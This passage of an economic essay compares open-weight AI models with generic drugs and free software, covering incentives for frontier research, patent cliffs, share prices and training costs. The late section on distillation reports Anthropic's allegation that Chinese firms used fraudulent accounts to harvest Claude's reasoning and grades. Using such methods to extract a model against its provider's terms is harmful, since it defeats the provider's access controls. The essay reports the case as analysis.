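| Same therapeutic category | 2.2% | 2.2 points |
| Same category, with a new patent on the active substance | 0.4% | 1.3 points |

The study counts each strength, form or pack size as a separate product, so the last row matters most. Products with a new patent on the active substance are the most likely to make the old drug obsolete, and their launches increased the most relative to their usual rate. Launches of minor variations and launches in other categories did not increase significantly.

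The evidence suggests that growing demand, which could attract both generic makers and new branded products, does not explain the link between the two. Sales in the affected markets did not rise around the time of a challenge. The effect was also stronger when the challenge came in the fourth year after approval, when the law first allows one for most new drugs. Where the company launched unusually many related products after the challenge, sales of its old drug fell, as one would expect if patients were switching to the new ones.

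The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The large percentages come from few launches. With 129 challenges and at most three years of data after each, an increase of 1.3 percentage points means roughly 20 extra quarters with a truly new product. The matching is also imperfect, because the factors Chu and colleagues used explain only about 10% of the variation in when challenges occur.

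Launches increased only among products that the FDA had approved before the challenge. The companies had already finished the research on these extra products and were deciding when to sell them, so the study is evidence that generics bring finished drugs out sooner, but not that companies did more research. Three years would also be too short to see most of the results of any additional research.

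An earlier release helps patients, but often gets them a drug only a few months sooner. In the study's data, half of new versions of existing drugs reached the market within two quarters of approval, and the average wait was 4.9 quarters. Companies need some of that time to prepare production and sales. More research could produce entirely new drugs, though patients might wait ten years or more for them.

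The study would not detect a company that stopped work on an improved drug before seeking approval. Patients have accused Gilead of doing this with a new form of its HIV drug tenofovir, which is less harmful to the kidneys and bones. Gilead halted development of the new form in 2004, later resumed it, and won approval in 2015, about two years before the older form faced generics in the United States. Gilead denies that it delayed the drug to protect its sales.

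### How research follows expected profit

Economists use an elasticity to measure how strongly research responds to market size. It is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, so an elasticity of 2 means that a market 10% larger leads to about 20% more new drugs.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, looked at how an ageing American population changed the markets for different kinds of medicine between 1970 and 2000. The large generation born after the Second World War needed different drugs at 50 than at 30, and drug research did not cause that change. A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

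*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used sales data from several countries to estimate that a market 10% larger would produce about 2% more new drugs, an elasticity of 0.23. Acemoglu and Linn's estimate implies about 40% more. The 2015 paper also estimated that one more new drug requires about $2.5 billion in additional revenue.

The smaller figure is more plausible for the industry as a whole. If a market grew by 10% and attracted 40% more drugs, each drug would earn about a fifth less on average, and companies could not sustain that for long. Both studies compare kinds of medicine, so some of the extra drugs in a growing market may come from research that companies moved from other markets. In that case, total research would respond less to market growth than either elasticity implies.

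Even if the number of new drugs responds only slightly to expected profits, lower expected profits eventually lead to fewer new drugs. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2021 that a policy that cut expected returns on the most profitable fifth of drugs by 15% to 25% would reduce the number of new drugs by 0.5% in the first decade and 8% in the third. The effect is delayed because most drugs due in the next few years are already in trials, so almost no reduction would be detectable after five years.

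Higher expected profit does not necessarily lead to more original research. Medicare began to cover prescription drugs in 2006, which made medicines for older people more profitable. Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla (2014), in *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation*, found that companies then developed more biotechnology products for older people's illnesses, but mostly for diseases that already had several treatments. If the reverse also holds, a fall in expected profit would mainly reduce the number of new drugs for diseases that already have several treatments. The study did not test this, and companies that lose income may instead cut their riskiest projects first.

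Thakor and Lo (2022), in *Competition and R&D Financing*, found that drug companies facing more competition held more cash, borrowed less and invested more in research relative to the assets behind their existing products. The study used the Hatch-Waxman Act as a source of competition that the companies had not chosen. Cash helps a company keep its laboratories open when a drug loses patent protection, as it helped Sun Microsystems after the dot-com crash. But a company's total research spending can still fall while rising relative to those assets, if the assets shrink faster.

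### The industry's research budget

PhRMA, the trade association of large drug companies in the United States, reports that its members spent $50.7 billion on research in 2010, $48.6 billion in 2011, $49.6 billion in 2012 and $51.6 billion in 2013, before adjusting for inflation. The industry's research spending stopped growing but did not collapse in the years around the expiry of Lipitor's patent, when several other best-selling drugs also lost protection. Pfizer cut its research spending by much more than the average.

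Research spending then began to grow again. The Congressional Budget Office's 2021 report *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* puts it at $83 billion in 2019, about ten times the yearly amount in the 1980s after adjusting for inflation. PhRMA's total passed $100 billion in 2021. Generics came to fill most American prescriptions over the same decades, so research spending can grow even when copying is widespread. This doesn't show that copying caused the growth, because Americans also spent far more on medicines and new drugs kept several years of protection throughout.

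R&D spending also rose as a share of sales. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the share was 18% to 20% from 2005 to 2014 and above 25% in 2018 and 2019. Unlike at BlackBerry, the ratio is not misleading here, because spending and sales were both growing. These figures are averages that include many small companies with high research spending and few products to sell, so they are higher than the figure for a company like Pfizer.

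The 15 largest drug companies spent a record $161 billion on research in 2023, according to the data company IQVIA. Acquisitions make such totals harder to interpret, because a company that buys a business whose main asset is a drug still in trials often has to record most of the price as research spending. Merck reported $30.5 billion of research spending in 2023, more than double the year before. About $10 billion of that was for its purchase of Prometheus Biosciences, and went to Prometheus's shareholders rather than to new experiments at Merck.

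### Keytruda and the current wave

Another wave of patent expiries is now under way. Several estimates put the annual sales that will lose protection by 2030 at more than $200 billion, though the figure depends on which drugs and years analysts include. The largest single case is Keytruda, a Merck drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. Merck expects it to lose its main American protection in 2028. Keytruda brought in $29.5 billion in 2024, or 46% of Merck's sales, whereas Lipitor made up about 15% of Pfizer's sales in 2011.

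Keytruda's sales will probably fall more slowly than Lipitor's did, because it is a biologic and biosimilars usually take sales more gradually than generics. AbbVie's American sales of Humira, also a biologic, fell by about 35% in 2023, the first year with biosimilars. AbbVie had used the extra years of protection to launch two newer drugs for similar diseases, Skyrizi and Rinvoq. Their combined sales were almost $18 billion in 2024, more than the drop in Humira's annual sales since 2022.

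Merck is preparing for its patent cliff mainly by buying and developing other companies' drugs. Besides Prometheus, it bought Verona Pharma, which makes a lung medicine, for about $10 billion in 2025, and that November it agreed to pay about $9 billion for Cidara, which was testing a drug to prevent flu. It is also cutting jobs, and says it will put the savings into new products. Its reported research spending rose from $13.5 billion in 2022 to $17.9 billion in 2024, but both figures include payments for outside projects. So far Merck has not cut research ahead of its cliff as Pfizer did in 2011, and it has less choice about replacing its main drug because that drug brings in almost half its sales.

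Some of the drugs that helped replace Lipitor's sales at Pfizer are now close to their own patent cliffs. In January 2013 Pfizer was about to launch the blood thinner Eliquis with Bristol Myers Squibb and was testing the breast cancer drug palbociclib, which it has sold as Ibrance since 2015. Ibrance is due to lose American patent protection in 2027 and Eliquis in 2028. Pfizer's *2025 Form 10-K* lists growth after 2028 among the company's priorities for 2026. Pfizer bought the cancer specialist Seagen in December 2023 and the obesity drug developer Metsera in November 2025. It has also licensed drugs from 3SBio and YaoPharma.

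The near-term loss is modest. According to Pfizer's *Q4 2025 PFE Earnings Release*, patent expiries will cost the company about $1.5 billion in 2026, against expected revenue of $59.5 billion to $62.5 billion. Pfizer spent $10.8 billion on research in 2024, or 17% of revenue, both higher than before Lipitor's patent expired. Its research budget will come under more pressure when Ibrance and Eliquis lose their protection.

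Biologics may also become easier to copy. In October 2025 the FDA proposed that many biosimilars should no longer need large clinical trials to show that they work as well as the original. Cheaper development would probably bring more biosimilars to market and push prices down faster. That would weaken one of companies' reasons for moving to biologics, although the original drugs would keep their patents and data exclusivity.

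## The precedents in the debate on open-weight AI, 2023–2026

People who compare open-weight AI with older free products usually claim either that open models will replace closed ones, as Linux replaced commercial Unix, or that open models will change how much the leading developers spend on developing better models. Either claim can be true without the other. Linux took over most servers while Microsoft's research budget kept growing, and Firefox prompted Microsoft to resume browser development when Internet Explorer still had more than 80% of the market.

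### Zuckerberg's appeal to Linux

Meta helped make open-weight models popular by releasing Llama in 2023, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. When it published the larger Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg explained why in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He recalled that the big computer companies had each spent heavily on a closed version of Unix, when few people could imagine advanced software being developed any other way. Linux first won users because they could change it and it cost less. In his account, it later became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix. He expected AI to develop similarly, and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

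Zuckerberg was right about the outcome but left out the role of cheap processors. Linux won most of the market by being good enough and almost free, while Solaris still had features that Linux lacked. This history supports the claim that open models could win, but not the idea that the most advanced work took place in the free product.

His prediction about Llama failed. In July 2026 Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, ranked the leading developers in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He put the closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, an open Chinese model third, and Meta sixth. According to Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Meta had also stopped publishing the weights of its main models by then, starting with Muse Spark. But two years is a short time to judge the wider comparison, since Linux took more than 25 years to run every computer on the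 list of the 500 fastest.

Zuckerberg also gave business reasons. Meta did not sell access to its models, so, unlike a company that did, it could give them away without losing revenue or the ability to pay for research. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's system the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. This reasoning matches Spolsky's advice about complements. It explains why Meta would give a model away, but not how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond.

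### Taylor's model of the incentive to race

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had addressed that question two months earlier in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (jessicata, 2024). She guessed that open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged, and used a simple model to show why.

Let $f(x)$ be the daily value to each customer of a model that cost $x$ to train. Taylor assumed that all customers are alike, that only one company sells a closed model, and that running a model costs nothing. If the best open model cost $x$ to train and the closed one cost $y$, a customer will pay only for the difference between them. With $n$ customers over $m$ days, the closed developer earns

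$$nm(f(y) - f(x))$$

A better open model reduces this revenue. But a developer that already has a model and is considering an upgrade, which would cost $z$ to train, cares about what the upgrade would add:

$$nm(f(z) - f(x)) - nm(f(y) - f(x)) = nm(f(z) - f(y))$$

The open model costs the developer the same amount with or without the upgrade, so it does not affect the decision whether to upgrade.

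Suppose there are 1 million customers and 300 days. The open model is worth $1.00 a day to each customer, the closed model $1.50 and the planned upgrade $2.00. The developer earns $150 million without the upgrade and $300 million with it, so the upgrade adds $150 million.

The result changes if people expect the open model to overtake the existing closed one. Suppose the open model improves after day 100 and becomes better than the existing closed model. The closed model's developer then earns nothing for the remaining 200 days unless it has upgraded, and even the upgrade sells for less.

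| Daily value of the open model after day 100 | Revenue without the upgrade ($ million) | Revenue with the upgrade ($ million) | Added by the upgrade ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (no change) | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| $1.40 | 70 | 220 | 150 |
| $1.60 | 50 | 180 | 130 |
| $1.80 | 50 | 140 | 90 |

If the upgrade costs $100 million, it is no longer profitable once the open model is worth $1.75, so only the open model worth $1.80 stops it. An open model can therefore take much of a developer's revenue without changing the developer's plans. The most important factor is how close the open model will come to the upgrade.

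A newcomer is easier to discourage. With the same figures, a company with no model of its own would earn $150 million by training the model worth $1.50 if the open model stayed at $1.00, but only $30 million if the open model were worth $1.40 from the start.

A free rival could increase the incentive in Arrow's argument but never can in Taylor's model, because a better open model lowers the price of the upgrade at least as much as that of the existing model. Readers who replied to her post looked for ways around this result.

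One reader imagined a developer that would prefer not to advance AI as fast as possible. It could hold back and live on the revenue from its current model if it had no open competitor, but an open model close behind would force it to work as fast as it could or go bankrupt. This would happen only if the developer cared much more about having some lead than about extending it.

With a small change to the example, the open model gives the developer a stronger reason to upgrade, which is what Aghion and colleagues mean by escaping competition. Suppose customers will not pay for an advantage worth less than 15 cents a day, because a contract and a monthly bill are a nuisance. When the open model reaches $1.40, the existing closed model is only 10 cents better, so it earns nothing after day 100. With the upgrade, the developer still earns $220 million in total, so upgrading now adds $170 million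 instead of $150 million.

Another reader thought the model ignored founders' psychology. People who start successful companies tend to be unusually confident, so poor profit prospects could take a long time to slow training, and in the meantime open models would push these companies to stay ahead. Sun and Nokia were also slow to cut research, but both had large cash reserves, whereas a start-up that depends on investors needs them to share the founder's confidence.

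Readers also pointed out that an open release can show other developers how to build a good model, which makes a new closed model cheaper to train as well as less profitable. A government that cares little about profit might respond only to the lower cost. Taylor acknowledged that several companies sell closed models. If two of them had equally good models and nothing else to distinguish them, each would undercut the other until the price was close to zero. She avoided this problem by assuming that each company specializes. In practice, the leading developers compete for many of the same customers, so this competition may make them hurry whatever happens to open models.

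### The comparison with generic drugs

The comparison with generic drugs also came up in the debate in 2026. The version most relevant to the AI race came from the technology writer Martin Alderson, who argued that spring that open-weight models work a bit like generics. When generics are available, he wrote, the big drug companies bring their prices much closer to the generic price and concentrate on new treatments that are a step ahead. The investor Tomasz Tunguz had, probably a few months earlier, likened DeepSeek's model to a shop's own brand of ibuprofen, which has the same active ingredient as Advil and costs 80% less.

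The history of drugs supports only part of Alderson's account. Prices fell steeply mainly for the copies. For new treatments, the work of Branstetter and colleagues suggests the opposite of Alderson's account, and companies had already developed the improved drugs in the study by Chu and colleagues.

Drug companies that moved to other diseases or to biologics could also expect years without competition from copies. A medicine gets about 20 years of patent protection, although development uses up many of them. Tunguz contrasted this with AI, where he thought a competitor could match a model within weeks. He asked how anyone could protect an asset that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and that others can copy in a month. If copies came that fast, the drug precedent would suggest less frontier investment, rather than the steady search for something better that Alderson described.

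Alderson's main worry was price. He borrowed from the economic theory of contestable markets, in which established firms keep prices down because customers could easily switch, even if few do. He admitted that the theory assumes new competitors face almost no unrecoverable costs, which is plainly untrue of training a leading model. He also feared that the open alternative would disappear, since Meta and Alibaba had begun to keep some models closed and other developers had tightened their licences. Companies can't withdraw Linux in this way, because anyone may continue developing it from the published code. The weights of an old AI model also stay available, but developers still need money to train the next one.

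### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, responded the next day in a post on X, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", or capital spending on things such as data centres. He was surprised that self-described accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, were so excited about them.

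Ball thought a world dominated by open models might end in "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as a public service. If nobody can earn back the cost of a leading model, someone else has to pay for it. Ball wrote that while he was in government, many supposed accelerationists had lobbied him to support a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would train models there at a subsidized price and then give them away.

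This is close to Schumpeter's argument that temporary market power pays for innovation. Ball offered no figures or historical cases, and The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* pointed out that his employer sells closed models and faces growing price pressure from companies like Moonshot. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong. OpenAI is well placed to know how cheap competitors affect its plans, but it also has a reason to exaggerate the effect.

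Spending on data centres is also a rough measure of frontier investment, because developers use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. The Decoder raised the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently. Cheaper AI could therefore increase spending on data centres even if developers spent less on training better models.

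Kristian Stout (2026) answered Ball in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on a law and economics website, arguing that commoditization does not necessarily deter investment. Linux does much of what Windows and macOS do, and it became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, while value moved to data, distribution and applications. Stout also objected that private companies supply open-source software, which is a public good, so a free product does not have to come from the state.

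Linux is good evidence against the charge of communism, since IBM, Intel and many others paid people to work on it, but it is weaker evidence about investment. Ball was talking about investment in the AI models themselves, and most of Stout's examples concern a different layer. Android and cloud computing brought new spending on products built on top of a free operating system. The makers of commercial Unix were selling the layer that became free, and Linux did not lead them to keep investing in it.

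Stout also argued that free models pose little threat if customers still want to pay for the best ones. If customers switch instead, in his view, they have judged that the best models are not worth the extra price. This is a reason not to mind a fall in frontier investment, but Stout implicitly conceded that one could happen. He also doubted that Chinese developers could be giving models away to ruin competitors, because they could hardly raise the price of a free model later. But a company can also recover the money it loses on a free product through a complementary one, as Google did with Android.

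The blog post *Open-source communism*, by continuouswritting, used programming languages as the precedent. Google, Microsoft and Meta all gave languages away and had no trouble raising capital. But none of them depended on selling a language, so their experience is weak evidence about a company that earns most of its money from access to its models.

Lambert agreed with Ball that strong open models would reduce investment in the leading developers, but disagreed about whether that was bad. In his Interconnects article, he argued that lower margins would leave these companies less profit to put into future models. Investors would also provide less money because they would expect the companies to be worth less in the long run. He expected both effects to delay the most powerful AI, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

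When Lipitor lost its patent, Pfizer lost only current income, but an AI developer could lose both current income and the expected reward for its next model. Lambert nevertheless considered the result good for society. He expected that more businesses would use AI because it would be cheaper, no single company would have so much power, and people would have more time to deal with new capabilities.

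Part of the disagreement is about how long a leading model stays ahead. Lambert thought Kimi K3 had cut the lead to about three to five months, down from six to nine. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with six as his best guess. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, wrote that it had been about six months for several years. All three estimates are longer than the weeks Tunguz suggested.

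In Taylor's model, a few months can decide whether an upgrade pays for itself. Suppose the open model in the earlier example instead matches the upgrade completely once it catches up. The upgrade then adds $500,000 for each day of its lead, so it must stay ahead for 200 days to recover its cost of $100 million. A nine-month lead would be enough, but six months would not. The figures are invented, but a real developer has to make a similar calculation.

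### The letter of July 2026

Meanwhile, the US government was considering action against Chinese models. On 22 July the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling one of Anthropic's models on an industrial scale. Two days later a group of technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models.

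The letter begins with the software pioneers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the companies argued that open-weight models could give AI a similar foundation. Fortune (2026) described the letter as a warning not to repeat past mistakes of over-restricting technology. But the letter's account of the 1980s is about companies that kept their code private, not a government that banned free software, so it is better evidence about the value of sharing code than about the effects of regulation.

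The companies predicted that open weights would increase competition, and therefore innovation, in chips, applications and services as well as models. They gave no figures for investment and did not discuss whether the leading developers would spend more or less on their next models. Both their prediction and Ball's could be true, because spending on applications can rise while spending on the best models falls.

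Many of the companies sell complements to open models. Nvidia makes the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computers, so both gain when people use more AI, whoever trained it. The letter started with 25 companies. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). OpenAI supported open weights about a week after Ball had called them decelerationist. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

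Anthropic did not sign. According to Astral Codex Ten, the company said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, which leaves its position unclear if most strong models come to have such capabilities. The researcher Yoav Artzi thought self-interest had taken over on every side, and complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that participants kept the discussion shallow to avoid exposing inconvenient complications.

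### Four lessons from open-source software

Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, makes the most detailed use of the software precedent. His October 2026 paper, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives four reasons why free and paid software both survived after the 1990s.

1. They often served different customers. Organizations with skilled engineers wanted code they could inspect and change, while others wanted a finished system and someone to call when it failed.
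2. Sellers of closed software added services such as security, consulting and managed databases, so they did not have to compete on the price of a licence.
3. Free components made new products cheaper to build, and demand grew. Free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, which then needed paid databases and cloud computing.
4. Closed-software companies found ways to profit from open source. Microsoft supported Linux on Azure, Amazon built services around other people's open software, and Oracle acquired the developer of MySQL, a popular free database.

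Taboga expects open-weight models to move profits between companies in much the same way, without eliminating them. He cautions that companies, rather than a community of volunteers, train these models at great expense and publish them for strategic reasons. He also notes that commoditization did hurt the firms whose main product became free, even though others gained.

Companies paid for much of Linux and nearly all of Chromium, so open-weight models differ less from earlier free software projects than it may seem. Chromium and Android are closer precedents than Linux because each depends mainly on one company's money and plans.

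### What share prices show

Taboga also compared how share prices moved after the release of two Chinese models, R1 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, but the market reacted mainly between 24 and 27 January. It reacted to Kimi K3 immediately, so he measured the change from 15 to 17 July 2026. The comparison has no figures from the earlier period for Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open-weight models.

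| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies lost most. DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model very cheaply, so investors expected developers to need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost most. Moonshot made no such claim and charged prices closer to those of the leading American developers. Taboga thinks investors saw Kimi K3 mainly as one more strong supplier, which was worst for similar companies without another large business. Alibaba also develops open-weight models, but it has income from online shops and a cloud service.

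These figures do not isolate the effect of either model, because companies were also reporting their earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip makers, and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so Taboga warns against treating them even as an upper limit on the effect. He also chose the dates partly by judgement. He reports falls of 1.8% for Anthropic and 5.0% for OpenAI, but these come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can distort prices. thezvi thought the market's reaction to R1 had made little sense.

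Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and their fear about chips did not come true. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. That counts against a simple version of Ball's claim, though nobody knows how much developers would have spent without open models, or how much of the new equipment was used for training. The fall in Zhipu's shares better supports Lambert's point about fundraising, because a company whose shares have lost a third of their value must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Zhipu also publishes open models, so open releases can hurt other open developers as well as closed ones.

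American developers released new models soon after R1 and Kimi K3 came out. thezvi says R1 forced them to speed up several launches, but does not show which dates changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3. It must have trained the model earlier, so Kimi K3 could have affected only the launch date. Some commentators suspect that American companies hold back finished models until a competitor catches up, but Taboga found no public evidence confirming this. If they do, open models may bring finished products out sooner without adding to research, as Chu and colleagues found with generics.

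### Did innovation keep going?

Taboga also concludes from the history of software that competition between open and closed products creates an ecosystem "in which innovation does not stall", and that open alternatives constantly stimulated closed-source developers. He offers no data on research spending or product quality, and his only reference for the history is a Wikipedia article.

The cases of browsers, phones and operating systems support the first part. The products kept improving after free versions appeared, although nobody knows how fast they would have improved otherwise. Microsoft's return to developing Internet Explorer is the best evidence that a free product can push an incumbent to improve its own.

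The stimulus was not constant, however. Microsoft and Opera gave up their own browser engines, Mozilla ended most of its work on Servo, and Sun and BlackBerry eventually cut research as their sales fell. In each of these markets, much of the later innovation came from other companies, often ones that earned their money in other businesses.

Taboga's examples of successful adaptation are Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, all of which survived. He leaves out the makers of commercial Unix that failed, so his account suffers from survivorship bias. Oracle, one of his examples, acquired MySQL by buying one of those failed makers, Sun. Sun had bought MySQL's developer in 2008 for about $1 billion, hoping to earn more from open-source software.

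## How open-weight models differ from free software and generics

Programmers can improve Linux a few lines at a time, and later contributors build on those improvements. A company that wants a much better AI model usually has to train a new one and pay for most of the training before it knows how good the model will be.

### The cost of a new model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, which takes thousands of specialized chips and can last for months. In fine-tuning, a developer adapts the model to particular tasks using far less data. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) points out that fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what pre-training does, so many outsiders can contribute adapted models, data and training methods, but few can contribute a new pre-trained model. The 150,000 published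 derivatives of Qwen, for example, adapt models that Alibaba had already paid to train.

Outside work still has value. Habibi found that researchers who study language models became significantly more active after Meta released Llama. The methods they publish can make the next model cheaper to build, including for closed developers.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* collects several estimates of training costs. Computing cost about $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek reported only $5.6 million for the model on which it built R1, plus about $294,000 for a late stage of R1's training. The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, and later analyses questioned DeepSeek's claims.

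Those models are now old, and developers rarely publish the cost of newer ones. The research organization Epoch AI estimates how many calculations went into training many of them. By its count, OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 20 times as many as DeepSeek's base model, and xAI's Grok 4 about 150 times as many. At DeepSeek's reported cost per calculation, training them would have cost about $110 million and $850 million, respectively. Epoch AI labels both calculation counts speculative, and the dollar figures exclude salaries and failed experiments.

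Catching up with a leading AI model costs less than building one first. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training computation. At DeepSeek's cost per unit of computation, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have cost about $10 million, not much more than Mozilla's budget for 2005. A well-funded non-profit could raise that once, but it would also have to pay for the research behind the model, and then pay again for each new generation.

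Linux is the worst precedent for the AI race, and new medicines are the best because each one needs its own expensive trials. But a generic maker doesn't pay to develop the medicine it copies, whereas Moonshot paid to train its own open-weight model. In this respect, Moonshot is more like a second company that develops its own medicine and gives it away.

### The cost of running a model

A copy of Firefox costs almost nothing to make and runs on a computer the user already owns. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 175 laptops with 16 gigabytes apiece. Most people who want to use the model must therefore pay someone with suitable hardware. Smaller open models can run on a good home computer, and according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they match the performance of the leading models within a year.

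Openness therefore moves the running cost from the developer to the user, as Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) assume in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In this respect, generics are a closer precedent than browsers, because every pill costs money to make.

Free weights don't guarantee a low price either. The table uses July 2026 figures from Taboga's paper. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the third column shows the cost of running each model on the same tests.

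| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (closed) | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced about twice as many tokens in the tests as the typical model, so testing it cost only 29% less. It was also the slowest of the six models tested, and a closed model was the cheapest to test. Other companies may undercut Moonshot once they can run the published weights themselves.

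Within days of the launch, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Closed developers can still sell computing capacity, speed and the software around a model, such as a coding assistant that runs programs and searches a company's files. They can also promise to keep a service running, protect customers' data and accept legal liability. A bank or hospital may need those promises, which don't come with downloaded weights.

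The services that closed developers sell with their models help them keep customers who would otherwise run open weights themselves. But anyone with enough chips can sell similar services around an open model, much as Red Hat sold support for Linux. A closed developer's services therefore help it less against a large cloud company that hosts open weights and makes customers the same promises.

### Months instead of years

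US law protects a new chemical medicine from generic competition for at least five years, and a biologic from biosimilars for 12 years. No comparable law stops a rival from training an equally good AI model and giving it away.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. The gap is six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one, not just within the margin of error.

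The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, plausibly because their developers focus more on improving public test scores. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones, so Epoch AI cannot compare those.

The gap also depends on the task. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. In its own cyber tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap had widened slightly while AISI's estimate of the cyber gap had narrowed, so there is no clear trend.

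If a product costs $300 million to develop, a company with five years of protection must earn $5 million a month above its running costs to recover the money in that time, while a company with four months must earn $75 million. Generics are therefore a poor precedent for the speed of copying. Linux is a closer one, since Valloppillil thought its programmers had needed only about two weeks to reproduce one function of Windows NT.

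The comparison with generics overstates the pressure on AI developers in one way. A pharmacist can substitute a generic for the original at once, but an open model with a similar test score may behave quite differently, so customers have to test it and adapt their software before switching. A developer's sales can therefore outlast its four-month lead in capability.

### Distillation

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger AI model many questions or tasks, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

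Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million attributed to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, and others allegedly had it grade answers. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error and needs a score for each attempt.

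Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. No court has ruled on the claims, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained Kimi K3 on such data. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations in a long debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells competing models and used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Even if its account is accurate, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the three companies' models gained from them.

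Distillation also has technical limits, especially on long tasks. A model that learns by imitation sees the situations that its teacher got into. If it makes a mistake of its own, it may reach a situation for which it has no example to follow. Suppose it departs from the teacher's path with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one departure in a task of $T$ steps is

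$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T$$

If a model has a 1% chance at each step of departing from the examples it imitates, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. A departure does not always ruin the task, but a model that has only imitated has had little practice at recovering. Developers can make copying harder still by hiding their model's reasoning. Taboga concludes that distillation may raise test scores without passing on the ability to recover from errors, and that nobody yet knows how well a leader's advantage will last.

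Free models that depend on distillation may stop improving if the leading developer stops releasing better models. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax valued the newest model most. Generics are the closest precedent, because their makers have nothing new to copy if originators stop developing medicines. Valloppillil expected Linux to slow down for a similar reason.

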